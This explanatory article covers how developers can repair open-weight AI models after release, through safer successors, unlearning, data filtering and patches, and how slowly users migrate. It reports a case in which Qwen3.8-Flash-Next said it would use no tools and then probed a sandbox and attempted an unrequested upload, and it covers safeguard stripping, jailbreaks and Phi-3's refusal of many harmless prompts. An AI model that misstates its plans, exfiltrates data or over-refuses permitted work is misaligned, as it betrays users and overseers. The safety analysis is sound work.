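# Fixing an open-weight AI model after release: safer successors, licence changes, guard models and hosting controls

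## What can a developer still control after releasing model weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers set during training, billions of them in a large language model, that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer or an image. They are ordinary computer files, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without an account, an internet connection or further contact with the developer. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

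With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can replace the model for every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, then restored the previous version after people outside the company found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the file-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could publish a corrected model and delete the old one from its page, but it could not replace or delete the copies people already had.

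After releasing a model's weights, a developer controls only its own download page, the licence text on that page, its future releases, and any paid service it runs itself. Everything else depends on what other people choose to do, and the developer doesn't know how many people use the model. Download counts are unreliable because automated systems inflate them by fetching the same files repeatedly, while a single download that serves a whole company is counted only once.

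### Versions, derivatives and compressed copies

Each version of an open-weight model is a fixed set of weights. Downloaded weights don't update automatically, as many programs do and hosted AI services can. To update an open-weight model, the developer publishes a new set of files alongside the old one, and a program that loads the old files will keep using them until someone points it at the new ones.

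Other people also make new models, called derivatives, from the released model's weights. One method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. This changes the weights a little but can change the behaviour a lot. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that Nous Research, a Texas AI lab, recently trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on about 52.8 million further tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and released the result as Arete-27B. On the lab's own evaluation, the share of answers containing Chinese state propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. Another method is merging, which blends the weights of two or more related models.

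Compression is the most common alteration and the least visible. It stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts 176 billion weights in total in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in the case below. They take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and would take up about 88 gigabytes at half a byte each, a common compressed size. The compressed copy answers slightly less well, but for most purposes its users won't notice.

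A derivative inherits its parent's flaws through its weights and keeps them unless further training happens to remove them. A fix to the parent doesn't automatically reach existing derivatives, so the developer at each stage has to redo the work. If Alibaba repaired Qwen3.8-27B, for example, Arete-27B would stay the same until Nous Research repeated its training on the repaired version.

### The path of a copy

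Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as a preview of the design of its next model family, Qwen4, saying it wanted to give outside programmers time to prepare. The team uploaded the files, with a descriptive page and a licence, to a model hub, a site that stores model files and distributes copies of them. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Others include ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, and Civitai, which specialises in image models.

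From there, anyone can upload the same files again, on the same hub or elsewhere. A copy uploaded by someone other than the developer is called a mirror. Others upload altered copies. On Hugging Face, for example, the user yobo2u offers *Qwen3.8 Flash Next AWQ*, a copy compressed with the AWQ method, from an account that Alibaba does not manage. Inference providers also take the files, run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. Their customers send prompts over the network and never handle the weights. The cloud company Vultr lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in its documentation. People also run models on private machines, such as a firm's server, a university cluster or a large desktop computer, where only the owner sees what happens.

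The developer's influence shrinks as a model spreads from the developer's own page to hubs, inference providers and private machines. Alibaba can edit or delete its own page in a minute. It can complain to a hub about somebody else's upload and ask an inference provider to switch models, but it can't act on a private machine. Any private copy can also become a new mirror, so a model can return to a hub after every public copy has disappeared. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harm. Each person who modifies a model can also introduce a problem that the original didn't have, so anyone who discovers a flaw must first establish where it came from.

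### What people discover after release

A "problem with the model" can mean a dangerous capability, a harmful behaviour or a weak safeguard, and the chance of fixing it depends heavily on which one it is.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do, once someone equips or instructs it well enough, that would help a person cause serious harm, such as writing working attack code. The developer may not know about it at release, because testers use the prompts and tools of their day and somebody else later finds a better prompt, connects the model to software that runs code, or fine-tunes it on specialised data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. An open-weight model can therefore be more dangerous two years after release than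 it was at first, because the methods for getting more out of it improve even though the file stays the same. The report also finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result.

A developer cannot remove a dangerous capability from copies that people already hold. It can try to build a successor without the capability, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, which has had mixed results so far. But the old files still work, and the people who want the capability have the strongest reason to keep them. Image models are the clearest real case. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

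A harmful behaviour is something the model does without anyone wanting it, such as inserting errors into code, running a command that nobody asked for, or giving flattering and dangerous advice, as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did. A fix can in principle reach everyone, because users want the behaviour fixed too. Further training, by the developer or someone else, can often change a behaviour. The Arete-27B case is some evidence of how few resources this can take, although the figures are the lab's own and concern political slant, which is probably easier to shift than a rare tool-use fault. The main obstacle is that users have to hear of the flaw, care about it, and replace the files.

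Developers can also add or strengthen safeguards, which are meant to stop people from putting a capability to harmful use. These include refusals trained into the model and separate filters on prompts and answers. Better safeguards help anyone willing to leave them on, but people who object can remove them. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could tamper with the protections of all of them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they call an outside filter "trivial" to disable for anyone who runs the model. They think tamper-resistant training can at best make removing safeguards burdensome.

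The risk from a weak safeguard depends on how much harm the model can do, and is small if the model can't do anything very harmful. If it can, a stronger safeguard in the next version protects only against people who wouldn't have gone to much trouble to misuse the model.

### The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next case

Unwanted behaviours of this kind can be very hard to spot. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published by the Canadian AI company Cohere on 26 October 2026, describes a recent example. Many firms choose open weights because they believe a model on their own servers can't leak their data. Cohere set out to challenge that belief.

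In *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cohere ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next through a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. The benchmark covers a security analyst's work, and the task was to write a rule that detects malicious file downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then issued commands that listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage location in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere ran the test in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access. Cohere argues that it would have succeeded on an ordinary laptop.

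This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests. When Cohere reran the same prompt from a clean start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere points out that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still see up to 100 such attempts.

The fault's low rate also makes a repair hard to verify. If a fault occurs with probability *p* on each call, the chance of seeing none in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. At one in 100,000, a tester needs roughly 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, assuming that the calls are independent and resemble the ones that triggered it. If Alibaba released a corrected version and it ran for 300,000 calls without the fault, that would show with 95% confidence that the new rate was below one in 100,000, which is what Cohere had already reported for the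 old version. Showing an improvement would take many more calls or a better understanding of the trigger.

Cohere looked for the trigger differently, by giving the model the opening of a command the model had written earlier and collecting hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model targeted an internal address from which machines on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds fetch their temporary access keys. After Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the model wrote a web address in 92% of continuations, up from 4%, and the share pointing to hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

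These percentages are startling, but critics argued that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour and had not measured how often it arises unaided, The Indian Express reports. That seems right about the follow-up test, which shows what the model tends to write once a suspicious command is under way but gives little evidence of how often such commands begin. The original upload attempt, though, happened without that steering. Outside researchers also offered a mundane explanation for the choice of Beijing: Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if those routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model would have learned to save files there.

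Cohere put the raw records and a script for reproducing the test on Hugging Face after developers asked for more evidence. One researcher who reviewed the records concluded that the model can make up suspicious web addresses, and found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere says it can't tell a training leftover from a deliberate mechanism.

Cohere also has something to gain, as CNA notes that it sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with free models such as Qwen. This is a good reason to distrust the framing, particularly the headline about Beijing. It's a weaker reason to doubt that the upload attempt occurred, since Cohere's rivals can examine the records. The practice-task explanation looks the most likely on this evidence, but only Alibaba has the training data that could settle it.

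CNA could not reach Alibaba for comment on the day. The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026) found no response from the company in Cohere's post or in TechCrunch's first report. In mid-November Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, with upgraded security measures. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company did not release the model's weights but promised smaller versions of the series soon. The newspaper connects the security measures with a run of incidents involving open-weight models and does not mention Cohere's test. Because its weights are closed, Qwen4-Max is no replacement for people who run Flash-Next on their own servers.

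The problem Cohere found in Flash-Next was an unrequested file upload, which is a behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, since any agent that can run commands can upload a file. A repair is therefore possible in principle, and users can guard against the consequences without waiting for Alibaba by cutting off the model's internet access, as Cohere did. Compressed copies of Flash-Next would probably behave the same way, because compression rounds the weights but leaves most of what a model has learned in place, although rounding might make so rare an event somewhat more or less frequent. A repair by Alibaba would not change those copies.

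### Four remedies and two yardsticks

Developers and those who press them to act have four main remedies, and each works on a different part of the path.

A developer can release a safer successor, which changes what later visitors to its page download. It can also change the licence, though this chiefly affects people who download later and firms that care about staying within the terms. It can offer a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and flags or blocks harmful ones, but this only works if whoever operates the machine running the model installs it. The developer can also put pressure on the hubs that distribute the files and the inference providers that run them. Only the owner of a private machine can change the copy of the model on it.

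How well a remedy works depends on who it is meant to protect, and from what. Ordinary users' exposure depends on how many people and firms who mean no harm still run the flawed version or rely on a service that does. A remedy that reaches half of them therefore removes about half the exposure. Many stay on old versions, often deliberately, so that their applications keep behaving the same way. Casual misusers, who would ask a harmful question if the answer came easily but won't work for it, belong in roughly the same group because they also use whatever version and settings are most convenient.

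Determined misusers, people or groups willing to spend effort on using a model for harm, need only one working copy. If a developer persuades hubs to take down nine of ten mirrors, they can still use the tenth. The takedowns help only to the extent that finding and running that copy now takes more money, skill or time, or carries a greater risk of getting caught. For a model with a dangerous capability, this is the most important measure of a remedy. It hardly applies to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because someone planning a crime gains nothing from a model very rarely sending a test file to Beijing.

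## What does a safer successor model actually fix?

The most direct remedy is a safer successor. A developer can build one by training the existing model to refuse more requests, by training it to lose specific knowledge, or by training a new model from scratch on data that omits that knowledge. They can also keep the old model and publish a small patch file that loads alongside it.

These options differ in cost and in whether the improvement survives further training. The second difference matters because people who want to misuse a model train it further to undo its safeguards, and ordinary firms can undo them by accident when they train it for their own work.

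### More refusal training

Developers train a language model in two main phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text and gains most of its knowledge. During post-training, the developer uses far fewer examples to teach it how to behave as an assistant, including which requests to refuse. This refusal training costs little compared with building a new model, because the developer starts from existing weights. It changes how the model responds to requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place.

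Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company did this for Phi-3, a family of small open-weight language models, in what it calls a "break-fix" cycle. The team collected examples of safe answers, mixed them into the ordinary post-training and scored the candidate models on automated tests. It passed the best ones to Microsoft's AI red team, a separate group that attacks models to find their weaknesses. The red team played both a typical chatbot user who simply asks for something harmful and a more skilled one who tries publicly known tricks. The team used the findings to choose the next batch of training examples, then repeated the process.

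After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to the red team's prompts. This probably overstates the improvement, because the red team's findings had also shaped the training examples.

Microsoft ran the cycle before release, while it still held the only copies. Any repair after release needs a new version. Phi-3.5 followed in August 2024, and the red team tested one of its models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The model resisted common tricks in all four languages, but role-play over several turns still led it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech.

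Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) compares Phi-4 with its predecessor, Phi-3, on the company's own tests, where lower scores are better. Phi-4 did better on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, scoring 0.073 against 0.107 to 0.123 for the three Phi-3 models. It did worse on requests to continue a harmful text, scoring 0.036 against 0.003 to 0.010. A firm that had chosen Phi-3 for a service where people paste in abusive messages might reasonably have kept it.

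Refusal training also makes models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones. The older Phi-2 refused 1.5% and 0.4%, respectively. Microsoft found the same trade-off in every model it compared.

Anyone holding the weights can deliberately remove a model's refusals, but refusals can also weaken unintentionally. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models in China, warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that further training on common, harmless datasets can have this effect. A hospital could therefore move to the safer version, train it on its own paperwork, and lose part of the improvement without noticing.

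### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as virology that would help someone make a weapon, while keeping the rest. It also starts from finished weights, so it takes little compute. A widely used method called RMU scrambles the model's internal activity when the model reads text on the unwanted subject and holds that activity steady for everything else. In ordinary testing, the model then appears not to know the subject.

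Removed knowledge comes back quickly with further training. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a test on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge without containing any. After a standard unlearning method, the model got 74% of the questions wrong, about what guessing among four options would give. After it was trained again on 60 examples from the removed subject, it got only 37% wrong. With a hardened version of the method, the model relearned less and got 64% wrong after retraining.

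*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) also tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some that their developers had presented as robust, and found that none could prevent relearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports the conclusion that existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it, much as refusal training does.

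Unlearning may still help people who want the fix. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method, K-FADE, whose effect also fails to survive further training. But the researchers found that reapplying the same change to the weights afterwards restored most of the effect. The original developer could therefore publish the correction once, and a firm that had already trained its own derivative could add it instead of redoing the repair. This would not stop a firm or a criminal from leaving the correction out.

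### Leaving the material out of the training data

With filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject from the data before pretraining, so there is much less knowledge to suppress later.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. The models differed mainly in how that data was filtered. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list taken from biology papers, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

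The team also had to correct its benchmark, WMDP-Bio, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions. It set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder format that did not show the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, over 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted best in all but one of the tests, and the team puts their advantage over post-training safeguards at more than tenfold. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's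 processing of harmful material. Filtering is therefore the one improvement that seems likely to survive a firm's routine adaptation and, up to a point, deliberate tampering.

That point is not very high. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues say that someone able to run a hundred steps of training could easily run thousands. They think good training material may be scarcer than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and material with real weapons value would probably take more expertise to assemble.

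Filtering has two other limits. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, and the filtered models did well when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both trained further and given such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model's help. That seems right for a single fact, but less convincing when a capable model can work through dozens of papers.

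Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for changing behaviour. Other teams that filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that rudeness and willingness to help with a crime need no precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text. If so, filtering would not have prevented a fault like GPT-4o's flattery.

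### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, with a much less encouraging result. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. After the same further training to stop them refusing requests, the two models scored about the same on biology, so halving the datasets had no substantial effect.

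Casper and colleagues conclude from the two results that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They say precise comparisons are hard because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. The results most likely differ because one filter was more thorough, since a model trained on half as many biology papers has still been trained on a great many. The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-oss is also loose, because the models may differ in other ways that hide the effect of filtering. Wallace and colleagues find their result somewhat reassuring, because if less biology data made little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting the missing data back.

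### Newer filtering results

Two studies from 2026 suggest that more careful filtering could do better, though in much smaller models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models know too little about weapons for a test to be useful. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, performed like an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The advantage grew with model size. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a subject to refuse it sensibly.

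In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. In a model with about a billion weights, it took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after their own method. That is about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but in their smallest model the factor was only three.

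Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the total, since a billion-weight model in this study was pretrained on about 20 billion. The figures also make ordinary filtering look far weaker than it did in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi tracked how well a model predicts medical text, which depends partly on vocabulary and style, and a model probably learns those faster than facts. Neither 2026 study tested a model close to the size of the leading ones, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists the real-world effect of such techniques as a key gap in the evidence.

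Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

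The main cost of fixing a released model by filtering its training data is pretraining a new one. The filter itself may take under 1% of the computing. Developers will therefore usually add filtering when they train the next generation, months or years after someone discovers the problem.

### A patch for the old weights

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fix closer to an ordinary software update. The operator leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts a short sequence of learned numbers in front of every prompt. This patch acts rather like a hidden instruction, except that training sets the numbers directly and they don't correspond to words.

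The developer makes the patch by collecting answers from a safer reference model and training the patch until the old model answers the same way. Training needs only the reference model's text, so the reference can come from another company. For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, the patch has about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. At two bytes each, they would take up about 400 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model. Training took 1.7 hours, and the patched model took 2.5% longer to run. The patch reduced toxic output by 69%. LoRA, a common method that adds small trained layers inside the model, reduced it by 73% but used 200 times as many numbers and slowed the model by 24%.

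The patch also worked on gender bias and on refusing harmful requests, where patched models did about as well as the safer models they copied. But combining patches weakened the toxicity fix. With a toxicity patch alone, 43% of the test prompts still produced toxic text. When the researchers trained the same patch to correct gender bias as well, the bias nearly disappeared but the toxic share rose to 58%. Averaging two separate patches left it at 100%, the same as with no patch. A developer that found a new flaw every few months would soon have this problem.

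A patch is most attractive to firms that cannot easily change models, because they can keep the version they have tested and add one small file. It is less clear whether a patch could stop something as rare as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's upload attempt, since a method that learns from examples of good and bad answers would need many examples of it. A derivative would probably need its own patch, because the numbers in a patch suit the weights they were trained with.

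Anyone who doesn't want the patch can leave it out and run the old file as before, without having to undo anything. The same is true of every method above. After Microsoft published Phi-3, existing copies of Phi-2 still refused only 1.5% of unsafe prompts.

### How a safer successor can help a determined misuser

A determined misuser can pick any model that is still in circulation. Suppose there are *n* of them, and let Cᵢ stand for what model *i* can do in some dangerous field after the misuser has stripped its refusals and trained it further. The most that the misuser can extract is then

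E = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ).

A successor adds one more value to the list, so E can't fall. It stays the same if the successor is weaker in that field and rises if the successor is stronger. How often the successor refuses doesn't enter into it. (The formula leaves out cost. A larger successor may be too expensive for some misusers to run, and a more efficient one may bring the same ability within reach of more people.)

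The gpt-oss study shows that refusals can hide what a model could do after further training. Wallace and colleagues asked what a skilled attacker could get out of the model with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one copy further for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking exercises. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%, and the model beat them after the further training. A safety comparison based only on the released version would have rated gpt-oss harmless on this test.

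Across the biology tests, the further-trained model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison. On external tests it averaged about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. It scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The version trained for hacking barely improved, partly because the original had never refused hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. No model completed any of the realistic network attacks without hints.

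OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even this treatment did not bring the model to "High", the level at which OpenAI expects a model to meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. It also reports that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In terms of the formula, OpenAI judged that gpt-oss raised E only slightly. The true rise may be even smaller, because OpenAI did not give the rival models comparable training and so underestimated them.

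That decision was defensible for one release, but the reasoning is less reassuring when every developer applies it in turn. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could raise open-weight models' capabilities to dangerous levels even if no single release makes a clear jump. OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products as High for biology in July 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag also holds for biology, open-weight models of that strength would have been expected around the middle of 2026.

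A corrected version with the same abilities helps ordinary users and gives misusers nothing new. If the correction comes only in a much stronger model, ordinary users still get the fix, but misusers also gain the extra capability. Developers would presumably release stronger models anyway, so it would be unfair to blame the safety work for that capability.

Filtering can limit what a successor adds to the capabilities already available from released models, but it can't remove any of them. It is most useful for a capability that no released model has yet, because a later model that lacks the capability doesn't make it available. Once a released model has the capability, filtering it out of the next one gives much less protection.

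### When a successor does work

A safer successor works well when users want the flaw fixed. For example, companies don't want their customer-service bots to delete files or flatter callers into taking bad advice. If a new version removes the fault, the old copies have no special value to anyone.

The new version also has to be a drop-in replacement. It should run on the same machines, accept the same prompts and tools, have licence terms that are no stricter, and answer much as the old one did. Phi-3-small refused a quarter of the safe prompts, which shows how a safety improvement can make a model a poor replacement.

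Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would be a good candidate for such a replacement. If the practice tasks in its training did teach it to save files to Alibaba's cloud, Alibaba could rewrite those tasks, repeat the later stages of training and publish the retrained model at the same size. Users would have good reason to want it, although the fault is so rare that it is hard to verify a fix.

Users have little reason to switch to a successor that removes something they value, as Stability AI found with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Even a welcome fix may not spread, because an open-weight update works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it, as Concordia AI and Z.AI point out.

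## Do users move to the safer version?

Nobody appears to have tracked how many users of a flawed open-weight model switched to its repaired successor, or how soon. Indirect evidence comes from hosting companies' request logs, scans of public internet servers, download counts, and studies of how people update the software around the models. It suggests that old versions stay in use long after newer ones appear, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of switching.

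### Hosted models

Migration should be fastest among the customers of inference providers, who can often switch versions just by changing a model's name in their program.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, analysed requests sent through AI Ping, a service that routes them between inference providers, from October to December 2025. DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models, which the researchers grouped together, drew 32.0% of requests among the 16 model families displayed, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 drew about 25%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also kept drawing requests after later Qwen models came out.

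Li and colleagues say that a claim of user inertia would need data they don't have, such as usage tracked from each release date or groups of users followed over time. Their three months of data are a single snapshot, so V3 and R1 could have been losing users quickly while still in the lead. The figures for V3 and R1 also include later revisions of both models, so someone who had moved to a revised R1 still counts as a user of the older family. About 89% of the requests came from inside China, and several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping.

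The figures are weak evidence about safety, because nobody had shown V3.2 to be safer than its predecessors and users had no warning to act on. They do show that people kept using the older model after the same developer's newer one became available on the same service.

People can also leave a model quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses figures from OpenRouter, another service that routes requests to hosted models. OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month. Meta's Llama models produced 37.4% of the open-model tokens there in January 2025, but by August no Llama model was in the top ten. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the tokens by January 2026.

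Those users were mostly switching to competitors' newer models, not to a repaired version of their old one. A repaired model might spread just as fast if it were also clearly better or cheaper, but a repair alone gives most users much less reason to switch.

### Models on people's own servers

Ollama is a free program for downloading open-weight models and running them on one's own machine. It doesn't require a password, and some owners leave their servers open to the internet. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for these servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and queried each one for its installed models. They collected data on 362 days and found 152,137 addresses, with about 13,000 reachable on an average day.

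Half of the 26,087 model names appeared on 18 days or fewer, but llama3, mistral and smollm2 each appeared on about 360 of the 362 days. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and had released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 by the time of the scans. Even so, llama3 still made up 2.8% of all model listings, compared with 3.0% for the common 8-billion-weight version of llama3.1 and 3.5% for llama3.2. On an average day, roughly 1,400 servers, about one in ten, listed llama3.

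The 360 days do not show that the same servers kept a model for that long, because a name counts as visible on any day when at least one server lists it. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and about 770 joined each day while about as many left. So some old models probably remain visible because people set up new servers and install a model from 2024, perhaps because a tutorial recommends it. These people had no earlier version to move from, and a warning sent to existing users would not reach them.

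The scans recorded which models a server had installed, but not whether anyone used them. They also missed every server behind a firewall. People who leave a server publicly accessible are probably less careful than average, so the survey may overstate how many old models a typical firm runs.

### Updates to the surrounding software

Xu and colleagues also recorded which version of the Ollama program each server ran, but the program version doesn't show which models a server held.

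For each of five security fixes to the program, the team listed the addresses still running an older version on the day the fix came out or, for fixes from 2024, on the first day with version data. By the end of the survey, only 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, and 30% to 65% had disappeared. For each fix, another 882 to 1,796 addresses joined later with software that was already out of date.

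The overall picture still improved for most of the fixes. For one of them, the share of servers running an older version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. But this happened mainly because new servers arrived with newer software, while the owners of old ones rarely updated. (A server that changed its address when its owner upgraded it would count as one departure and one arrival, so the true upgrade rate may be somewhat higher.)

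Updating Ollama is free and closes a known security hole. Replacing a model is a bigger step because it changes every answer. If so few of these owners updated the program, probably few would replace a model. The turnover also suggests that developers could make the repaired version the default for newcomers, on the download page and in the instructions that people copy.

A similar hint comes from Keras, a software library for building and running machine-learning models. On 5 March 2025 its developers released version 3.9.0, which fixed a flaw that let a doctored model file run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports downloads over the next three weeks. Version 3.9.0 was the most downloaded, but the second and third most downloaded versions, with 1.1 million and 900,000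 downloads, both dated from 2023. No other release in the 3.x series passed 500,000.

Digregorio and colleagues call this a hint of slow adoption, not rigorous proof. The counts include downloads by automated systems that fetch the same old version each time they run. Like the Ollama upgrade figures, the counts cover software that people use with models, so they reflect updating habits rather than the use of any particular model.

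### What download counts leave out

Download counts are the most widely available figures on open-weight models, but they are a poor measure of whether users move to a safer version. Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand, who track about 1,500 language models on the site, note that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. The smaller model is cheaper to run, and automated tests inflate its count further.

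Other people's copies also draw downloads away from the developer's page. In *Darwin Family* (2026), the developers of a small family of language models counted about 33,000 downloads of their official files and about 63,600 of versions that other people had compressed or re-uploaded. Counting only the official page would have missed about two-thirds of the total.

Lifetime totals also favour old models, which have had more time to be downloaded. In Lambert and Brand's list for May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released in July 2024, led the models of 7 to 9 billion weights with 152.4 million downloads. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, had 63 million. Version 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model had 58.7 million and its direct successor, version 0.3, had 31.3 million, but this gap doesn't show that more people were using version 0.2 in May 2026. Monthly figures for each version would help, but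 they would still leave out a firm that downloaded a model once in 2024 and has run it every day since.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads follow the same trends as the other usage data they have. That is plausible for comparing countries or large companies. But Llama was second in lifetime downloads, with 476 million by March 2026, months after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. A developer who used downloads to estimate how many people still run a flawed version could greatly overestimate or underestimate the number.

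### Why people stay

People who deliberately stay on an old version often do so by version pinning, which means setting an application to use one exact version of a model. Hugging Face keeps past revisions of a model's files, and a program can request one by its identifier. If the developer later overwrites the files under the same name, a program that downloads the model again will get the new files, but a program with a pinned revision will keep loading the old ones.

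Researchers pin model versions so that others can repeat their work. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that nobody can replicate studies that used a closed model after the company withdraws it, while anyone with open weights and enough computing power can keep running a known version. The ability to keep using an old version is therefore one reason people choose open weights.

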